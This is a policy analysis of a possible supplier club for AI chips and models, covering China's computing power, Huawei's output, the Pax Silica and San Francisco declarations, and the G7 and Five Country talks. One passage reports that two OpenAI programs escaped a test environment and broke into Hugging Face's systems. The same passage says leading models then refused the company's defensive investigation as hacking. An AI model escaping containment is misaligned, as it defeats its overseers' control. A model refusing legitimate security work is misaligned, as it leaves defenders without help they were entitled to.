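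The bill has already led one member of a future supplier club to publicly oppose the club's largest member, which the bill's sponsors cannot have wanted. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing and told reporters that the Netherlands was trying to prevent the bill's passage. According to Chen, a joint declaration from the visit reaffirmed the importance of consultations on export controls between the Netherlands and China, the club's main target.

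Still, the disagreement is narrower than the language suggests. Šefčovič says the EU also wants to keep dangerous technology from being misused. Sjoerdsma's complaint about equipment that cannot make AI chips implies that a shorter list would be easier to accept, as does Gallego's objection that the bill is too broad. The Netherlands and Japan might agree to a version limited to machines and services that advanced AI chips require, especially if it gave them enough time to change their rules.

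Allies would also need to know that compliance would end the threat. Under both texts, if an ally adopts the controls after the deadline, American officials "may" lift the US restrictions but do not have to. The officials would also review the list of equipment every year, so an ally could match the whole list and find new items on it 12 months later. The Australia Group's members accept additions to their lists partly because each member could have blocked them. If Washington wants its allies to enforce a list for many years, it will probably have to give them a real say in what goes on it.

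## Can the club work with China outside it?

A supplier club could keep China short of advanced AI chips for several years without China's cooperation, because Chinese factories produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. It could not stop Chinese companies from supplying everyone else, and they already give away models that trail the best American ones by less than a year. The club could therefore work without China if its aim were to slow a rival, but it would eventually need China's restraint to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists.

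### A target and a rival supplier

China would pose two problems for an AI club. Members would want to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and their success would depend on how well they enforced their own export laws. They would also worry that a Chinese company might supply a buyer they had refused, which their own laws could do little to prevent.

Suppliers outside the Australia Group were only a minor problem at first. Iraq and Libya had bought from Western suppliers, so the governments that met in 1985 could close most of the known routes by regulating their own companies. Outside suppliers mattered more as chemical industries spread, and the Group's best response was to admit some of the countries where they were based. India, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries, joined in 2018. An AI club formed to restrict China could not do this, because China is the outside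 supplier it would most need to admit.

### How much computing power China has

Recent estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%. The lowest is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the next lowest is from a database of chip imports described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The highest is from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

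| Estimate | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Just over 5% | Not given as a national total | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | About 10% | 72% | AI computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022 |
| UN scientific panel | About 15% | About 75% | The 500 largest AI supercomputers |

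Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million in total, a tenth of the 20 million or so in the world. None of the three estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

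Chinese state media give a higher figure. In the Global Times article *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a senior Chinese engineer puts China at 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States at 46%. That category may include ordinary servers, so the figure is better evidence of how China wants to present its position than of how many AI chips it has.

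The largest sites show a similar gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### What Chinese factories can make

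Chinese chips have taken over much of their home market. The research company IDC found that Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), a report for the trade paper DIGITIMES, puts the combined share of Chinese makers at more than half. Besides Huawei, they include Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip company T-Head.

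But it is half of a market that export controls have kept small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, on 4-bit numbers | 2,000 trillion operations per second | 13,500 trillion |

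Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its best chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking more chips together, and plans a system of 8,192 this year. Epoch AI considers linking chips Huawei's most competitive area. But the chips in such a large system share parts of the network, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps most of the traffic local.

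Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half will use slower memory. Only 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

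If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. After that, the weakness of its chips would matter more. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and probably won't have its own before 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

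These forecasts could be wrong because they depend on uncertain estimates of factory output, and Huawei has surprised American officials before, including in 2023 with the advanced processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone. Still, Huawei could do several times better than Epoch AI expects and remain far behind.

Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Part of China's recent chip output therefore came from future members of the club, and better enforcement could have reduced it.

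### The gap between models

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months, although the United States has about seven times as much computing power. Technical ideas spread quickly through papers, open models and people who change jobs. Chinese developers have also trained their models on answers from American ones.

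The American lead over China may now be growing. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at nine months, up from three to six. Parekh says Chinese companies stayed close behind by using smuggled chips, chips rented in neighbouring countries and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November. It's too early to see the effect of those measures in new models.

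Chinese developers have complained of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it. A month later Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. These statements fit the estimates of supply, though companies have some reason to exaggerate, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind.

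Huawei's chips appear to have been a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones.

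### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

The case that export controls bought time rests mainly on chipmaking. Without the controls, Huawei could have had TSMC make its chips, used the best South Korean memory and stayed closer to Nvidia. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep its chip controls because Huawei cannot catch up.

More computing power also has benefits that don't show up in a comparison of the best models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will become more valuable as AI improves, since whoever has more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. Parrack concludes that this advantage is probably large enough for the United States to develop frontier AI more slowly and carefully. If so, the controls gave American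 companies time to work on safety, which they can use only if they slow down.

On the other side, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the limits instead of being held back by them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which the first US rule had failed to cover, so the example is weaker than it looks. But the general point about efficiency is sound, and Kaplan's account of the Claude models supports it.

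Controls have also brought Huawei more customers. Epoch AI describes how this could improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to run demanding models on Huawei's. They find faults and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for the next laboratory to use. Chinese developers may be more willing than American ones to share the details of their models with a chipmaker. This process is at an early stage, and the laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

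Some of this substitution would have happened anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls. Its government has also pushed buyers away from American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Nobody can say how large Huawei's share would be if neither the American nor the Chinese government had intervened.

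American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* sensibly concludes from CoCom that controls can delay a rival but rarely stop it. The length of the delay depends on which goods the controls cover. Refusing to sell chips to China increases demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. A club that controlled only chips would therefore help create a rival supplier without limiting its output. This is another reason to prioritize equipment, despite the quarrels with the Netherlands and Japan.

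### What a refused buyer could get from China

Huawei has little reason to export many AI chips while its Chinese customers are short of them. The Chinese government might want some exported anyway, to build goodwill with other countries or to establish Huawei's technology in new markets.

Members of a rival-focused club would have little reason to mind Chinese chip exports, because every chip sent abroad is one fewer for a Chinese laboratory. Members of a use-focused club should worry much more. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, buyers would receive the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, more than 100 times the threshold at which the new US rule on remote access applies to a data centre. A country cut off from American chips for refusing to regulate AI could use Huawei's instead.

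China is already a larger supplier of models than of chips. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responded in July after two OpenAI programs escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Its security team tried to use leading American models to work out what the intruders had done, but the models refused because the request looked too much like hacking. The team then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

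The episode involved safeguards, not export controls, but a company that lost access under a licensing rule could make the same choice. If open Chinese models stay six to nine months behind, a control on a closed American model delays a determined user by about that long. The delay can still be valuable, because software companies could use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find, before attackers get a similar one. But the members would have to plan for the end of the delay, which the Australia Group has never had to do with nerve agents.

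### Two treaties, and none for AI

The Australia Group's members can refuse to supply a chemical weapons programme without seeming to take sides, because almost every country has promised not to have one. According to Brockmann, the Group's guidelines refer to Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbid countries to help anyone acquire the weapons. The guidelines also commit governments not to impede trade that could not contribute to such weapons or to terrorism, in line with both treaties' articles protecting peaceful commerce.

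When the Australia Group began in 1985, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still legally make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. A supplier club can evidently form before there is a complete ban, as long as its members are responding to something most governments already condemn.

Governments have no such agreement about advanced AI. International law does not forbid China from buying a million chips or training a better model than any American company has. Members of a club aimed at China could cite only their own preference that it not do so. That preference may be a good reason for their own policy, but it does not oblige Brazil or Malaysia to help.

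Such a club also could not honestly copy the Australia Group's promise about peaceful trade. If a Chinese hospital ordered a thousand of Nvidia's newest chips for a peaceful purpose, American officials would still presume that they should refuse. They worry that the chips would add to China's overall computing power, or that the army might use them later. Members of the Australia Group also consider the risk of diversion under its guidelines, but to a weapon that the buyer's own government has renounced.

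Existing treaties cover some uses of AI. A government that used a model to design a biological weapon would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, just as it would if human scientists did the work. These treaties give a club a legal starting point, but a far narrower one than the current controls on chips.

### How China sees export control clubs

China's complaint that the export control regimes hold back poorer countries is older than the dispute about AI chips. Since 2021 the UN General Assembly has adopted three Chinese-proposed resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology. The first urged countries to promote trade in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. Seventy-eight countries voted for it, while the United States and most of its allies voted against. The resolutions are not binding,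 but they show how China could rally opposition to an AI club whose rules restricted developing countries.

Yet China also accepts such clubs when it is included in them. It has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004 and once wanted to join the other three regimes. SIPRI notes that a Chinese government white paper published at the end of 2025 emphasised China's active role in the nuclear group and its contacts with the others.

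China's own export controls fit badly with this position. They go well beyond any regime's lists, and SIPRI says China has imposed some of them suddenly, without a clear technical justification. China has used them against US technology restrictions and tariffs, against Japan after remarks by its prime minister about Taiwan, and against European companies that it accused of arming Taiwan. Chinese officials also learn from the licensing process which foreign companies depend on Chinese materials. In October 2025 China announced an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, covering foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the measure the next month under a truce with Washington.

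These counter-controls have worked at least once. SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart shipments of rare earths and magnets. China could use the same pressure on an AI club by offering to exempt whichever member relaxed its controls first. If the club worked by consensus, its members would find it hard to agree on who should bear the shortage.

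China is building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to share the benefits of AI, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. It would not control exports, but it could attract the countries that an AI club would want as hosts by offering them technology without asking them to inspect data centres. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the official case against the American alternative, which it calls "an exclusive small circle".

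### Could China take part?

The simplest way to include China would be to make it a full member, but this would probably fail. Members could hardly use the club to keep chips from a fellow member, and because decisions require consensus, China could block every addition to the control list, as Russia does at Wassenaar. China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is discouraging. After joining in 2004, it agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, although the group's rules bar such sales to countries that do not put all their nuclear sites under international inspection. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the reactors. It has also held up India's application to join since 2016.

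SIPRI proposes a smaller step, in which the three other regimes would review China's old applications. This might encourage China to bring its own controls closer to the common lists. SIPRI admits that this would be highly challenging at present, and that China might not give up its controls now that it has discovered how much power they give it. For the Australia Group, the result could be a loss of the like-mindedness that has kept its lists up to date.

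A country can restrict its exports much as a group's members do without joining the group. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish its own export control list. In return, the United States agreed to waive sanctions on Chinese companies and resume licensing launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. The list China published in August 2002 closely resembled the Missile Technology Control Regime's. But the bargain improved China's law more readily than it changed what companies did. By the time the list came out, the United States had imposed new sanctions on a Chinese company for missile-related sales to Pakistan.

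A similar arrangement for AI would need a goal that China and the United States share. The most promising is keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, which the Australia Group added to its own aims. The two governments could draw up a very short list, limited to models that give much more help with making biological or chemical weapons than anything already public. Each would require its own developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of such a model or sending them abroad. The list would leave out chips, so the two governments would not have to settle their argument about who may buy them.

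UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, provides some law to build on. It requires every country to control materials and technology, including items on national control lists, that could help non-state actors get weapons of mass destruction. If China and the United States both listed these models, each could argue that the other had a legal duty to enforce the control.

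The arrangement would also be unusually easy to monitor because the release of a model's weights is public, unlike a secret shipment of chemicals, and other governments can test the model within days. But by then it would be too late to reverse the release, so the agreement would depend on tests before release, run to a common standard by institutes that both governments trusted. In July a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, which might provide a first point of contact.

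Biology would be a better place to start than hacking. Both countries have renounced biological weapons, but their intelligence agencies break into computers and would want to keep the best tools for themselves. An entry for hacking would also cover the coding models that Chinese companies most want to give away.

China would need to believe that the tests were not meant to hold back its open-weight companies, which use free distribution to win users from richer American competitors. It would probably ask for the same limit on American developers. It would also have to keep the promise during a trade dispute, which is unlikely if either government uses the list as leverage, as both have used chips and rare earths. China would also be unlikely to keep the promise if the list gradually widened from weapons to general ability, because it would then be enforcing American chip policy on itself.

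The first real evidence of Chinese interest would be a company in China withholding a model because it had failed such a test. The United States may find its side of the bargain at least as hard to keep, because American courts might not let the government forbid a company to publish a model, which Chinese officials can do.

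## How close have governments come to forming one?

Governments have not formed a supplier club for AI. The closest is Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries and the European Union that have signed a declaration on AI supply chains. It has plans, but no common control list and no rule about refused licences. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed sharing American models with allies, and in August the home affairs ministers of five English-speaking countries discussed which models need government scrutiny. Neither meeting produced rules that licensing officers could apply.

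### Who has joined Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some later accounts add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but The Korea Times (2025) reported at the time that both attended without signing.

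The United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed in January 2026. India, Sweden and Finland had also signed by the second summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June.

The EU took longer to decide. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted it to sign, while France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize" Europe. According to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*, France and several other states asked who would govern the initiative and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. The member states' ambassadors authorised the signature in early June. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament never debated it and that nobody published an impact assessment.

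A senior European Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the signature was on behalf of the EU. Germany and the Netherlands joined at the same time, according to RANE's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to follow that week.

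Published totals of signatories vary. Helberg put the number at 22 at the summit, and Kertai counted 25 by August, which matches 24 countries plus the EU. Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

The next table shows the positions of the participants that matter most to an AI club. The San Francisco Declaration is a second, more specific text from November 2026.

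| Participant | Importance to a club | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, equipment, cloud companies | December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | December 2025 | Signed |
| Singapore | Resale and data centres | December 2025 | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Data centres | January 2026 | Signed |
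| Netherlands | EUV machines | June 2026 | Not signed |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | June 2026 | Not signed |
| European Commission | EU export control law | June 2026 | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Chip fabrication and packaging | Separate statement | Not signed |

By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica included the three governments that could control chipmaking equipment. It also included all five governments that a lasting club for AI chips would need, if Taiwan's statement counts.

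### What the signatories promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long and does not name China. Most of it concerns investment. The signatories want to build supply chains together for minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They also want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to counter dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices).

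In the one sentence that bears directly on export controls, the governments say they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies. The word "respective" leaves each government free to decide what to control, if anything, whereas the Australia Group's guidelines commit governments to refuse certain sales.

Pax Silica's signatories also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted the same countries into tiers. It noted in March that Pax Silica carried no licensing requirements.

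Despite the promise of access, a US export control directive had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for almost two weeks by the time the second summit opened on 25 June. Companies in Japan, Britain and South Korea lost the models too, although their governments were founding signatories. The declaration did not give those governments a right to advance notice.

The summit was mostly about business. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced a training scheme with Stanford University, a plan for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and PaxPass, a system to speed AI-related cargo through Panama.

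Thirty-five governments also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This would be hard to reconcile with the kind of club that Trager and colleagues propose, in which countries earn access to chips by regulating their developers.

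PaxPass is the project that could help most with export controls. The State Department wants a platform that verifies shipments cryptographically, compares cargo manifests with customs declarations and flags risky shipments for inspection. Such checks might have exposed the smugglers in Texas who labelled Nvidia chips as "adapter modules". But the diversion cases prosecutors have brought mostly involve Southeast Asia, and the pilot is in Panama. Bean says in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that a second phase would include India and Indonesia, which would be more useful for tracking chips.

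It is unclear how much money backs these plans. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it invited bids of up to $50 million for the cargo platform. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the Department had spent. The public listing for the cargo project gave its total funding as $0, which may only be a clerical discrepancy.

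### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg brought the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates together in San Francisco for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission did not sign, and Bureaucracy Times still listed only ten signatories on 3 December. Their absence is not necessarily a refusal, because the name of the event suggests that Helberg may have invited only the earliest participants. Either way, the Netherlands is not a signatory to the more security-minded of the two texts.

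The ten governments agreed to protect two kinds of asset, according to the State Department's account in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities. They qualify if a hostile buyer could use them to gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, create "undue economic leverage" or endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

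This is the closest any group of governments has come to a shared definition of what an AI club would control. But it defines only a category, so an exporter could not use it to decide whether a particular chip needs a licence. The Australia Group's entry for chemical reactors, by contrast, gives a range of volumes and a list of materials. The San Francisco signatories would have to agree on an equally exact definition for processors, and they have not said they intend to.

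The reference to economic leverage would also make a shared list harder to defend, because a government that refuses a sale to protect its bargaining position is pursuing an economic interest that its partners may not share.

The declaration proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI across the economy;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure industrial and logistics hubs;
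- security and resilience.

The last of these would be the natural place to negotiate a control list. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the agreement creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measures would depend on later decisions. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily nevertheless accuses the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain".

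Singapore's signature gave it little protection. Four days after the retreat, the US rule on remote access imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going there. The United States may have good reasons to worry about chips passing through Singapore, but in a working supplier club, a member with adequate controls would expect easier trade with the other members, or at least a chance to discuss the problem first.

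### The G7 talks on "trusted partners"

On 15 June 2026, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian, representatives of several member governments approached the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Next Web reports that they suggested a scheme to let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. Three days earlier, Lutnick's department had sent Anthropic the directive restricting access to such models.

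In Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), three diplomatic sources described the idea of exempting a limited number of trusted partners from the ban on foreign users. Supporters argued that allies could then use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, took the lead. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed options with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and led talks with the other leaders and technology executives on 17 June. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes diplomats describing the conversations as "delicate and evolving". Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening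 access* (2026).

The G7 leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. That work is useful but has little to do with deciding who may buy or use a model.

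The company heads seemed more receptive than the US government. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says their apparent support for fair access would have pleased the other six G7 members. But Anthropic could not exempt a French hospital from an American directive, even if it wanted the hospital as a customer.

The US government does not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected the scheme. The Commerce Department's partial exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June used the allies' phrase, but the US government chose the organisations without involving the G7. Four days later, the Department lifted all the controls, which restored access without any agreement between governments and removed the main reason to negotiate one.

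The allies are therefore about as exposed as before. The US government could issue a similar directive at any time, and it has not told them how it would decide whom to exempt. In August it met the major AI companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting rules were not public.

A trusted-partner scheme would differ from the Australia Group even if Washington agreed to it. Australia Group members are mostly suppliers, and they decide together what to withhold from dangerous buyers. Six of the seven governments in Évian were mainly customers. They wanted an exemption from one supplier's rule, and the proposal as reported would not have given them a vote on the rule.

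### What the Five Country ministers discussed

The Five Country Ministerial is a yearly meeting of the home affairs, interior and security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. All five countries belong to the Australia Group. The ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, and *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026) contains their full communiqué.

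The ministers discussed the national security implications of AI models and the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They did not publish any such characteristics, promise to agree on them or set a date to return to the subject. They also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI emergency.

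The discussion was still about the right question, because a club could not list AI models without answering it. The five governments also trust one another with intelligence, which would help with any details too sensitive to publish.

But the ministers in Sydney do not generally run export licensing. The Commerce Department handles most of it in the United States, and the Department of Defence does in Australia. Any common definition would have to go to other ministries before it affected an export.

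The communiqué goes a little further on access. The ministers committed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. Britain and Canada, which both attended the G7 in June, now have at least a written commitment on access that an American minister has agreed to.

The same communiqué is firmer on illegal drugs. The ministers promise collective action against people who make and ship synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to produce them. They also want stronger controls to reduce diversion "at the source and along transit routes". This is close to what the Australia Group does for weapons chemicals, but the ministers promise nothing similar for AI.

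### How the arrangements compare with the Australia Group

In this table, "promised" means governments have put a commitment or plan in a signed or published text, and "discussed" means they have only talked about one.

| Australia Group's working part | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | G7 talks | Five Country communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common control list | Missing | Missing; broad categories exist | Missing | Missing; model characteristics discussed |
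| Licensing guidelines | Missing | Missing | Missing; exemptions discussed | Missing |
| Denial notices | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| No-undercut commitment | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Enforcement exchange | Promised in general terms | Promised in general terms | Missing | Missing for AI exports |
| Technical group | Missing | Promised: a working group on security, with no stated role in licensing | Promised, but for economic and financial effects | Missing |
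| Secretariat | Missing; the State Department organises meetings | Missing; the State Department organises meetings | Missing | Missing |
| Admission criteria | Missing | Missing | Missing; "trusted partners" discussed | Missing; five fixed members |

No existing arrangement for AI chips or models includes denial notices or the no-undercut commitment. Governments could not add them to Pax Silica now, because both depend on a common control list, which it lacks.

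The closest thing to a common list is the set of national controls on chipmaking and quantum technology that the United States and its partners have linked since 2024. These controls fall outside all four columns of the table. Pax Silica has not taken over that work or settled the dispute over the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government was opposing in Washington and Brussels five months after joining Pax Silica.

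### A weak club or an early one

In CEPA's *Pax Silica*, the semiconductor executive Christopher Cytera objects that the coalition's conditions for joining are unclear and its commitments vague. He also complained that Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were missing, but they signed in June. The criticism that has held up best concerns American conduct. Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security on the US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a fee while asking partners to coordinate their controls: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

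Bean acknowledges complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He also finds few tangible results so far. But he considers it the best-placed group of its kind, partly because Washington can tailor its arrangement with each partner to what that partner can offer.

That flexibility helps much less with export controls than with investment, because a no-undercut rule depends on partners telling one another about the exports they refuse. If each partner dealt mainly with Washington, Washington would decide whether to tell the others about a refusal.

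The better argument for Pax Silica is its membership. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to none of the four export control regimes, but they have all joined the United States, Japan and South Korea in signing a text on protecting sensitive technology. A group of chip producers would badly need Singapore and the Gulf states. Bringing them into a new organisation would probably take longer than adding a narrow agreement on chips to one they have already joined.

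The Australia Group has never had binding force, so the lack of it is a poor reason to dismiss Pax Silica. Both began with a small meeting that settled little. After a year, Pax Silica has more members, more prospective funding and a more detailed programme than the Group had at that stage.

The Australia Group began with the narrow job of aligning licence rules that its members already had. Pax Silica's members began with minerals, ports, energy and investment, and many of them have no chip controls to align. The working group on security could take up the job of aligning controls if the ten San Francisco signatories gave it a short list of chips and machines to discuss. It would then need the Netherlands and Taiwan to take part, but neither has signed the declaration that proposed the working group.
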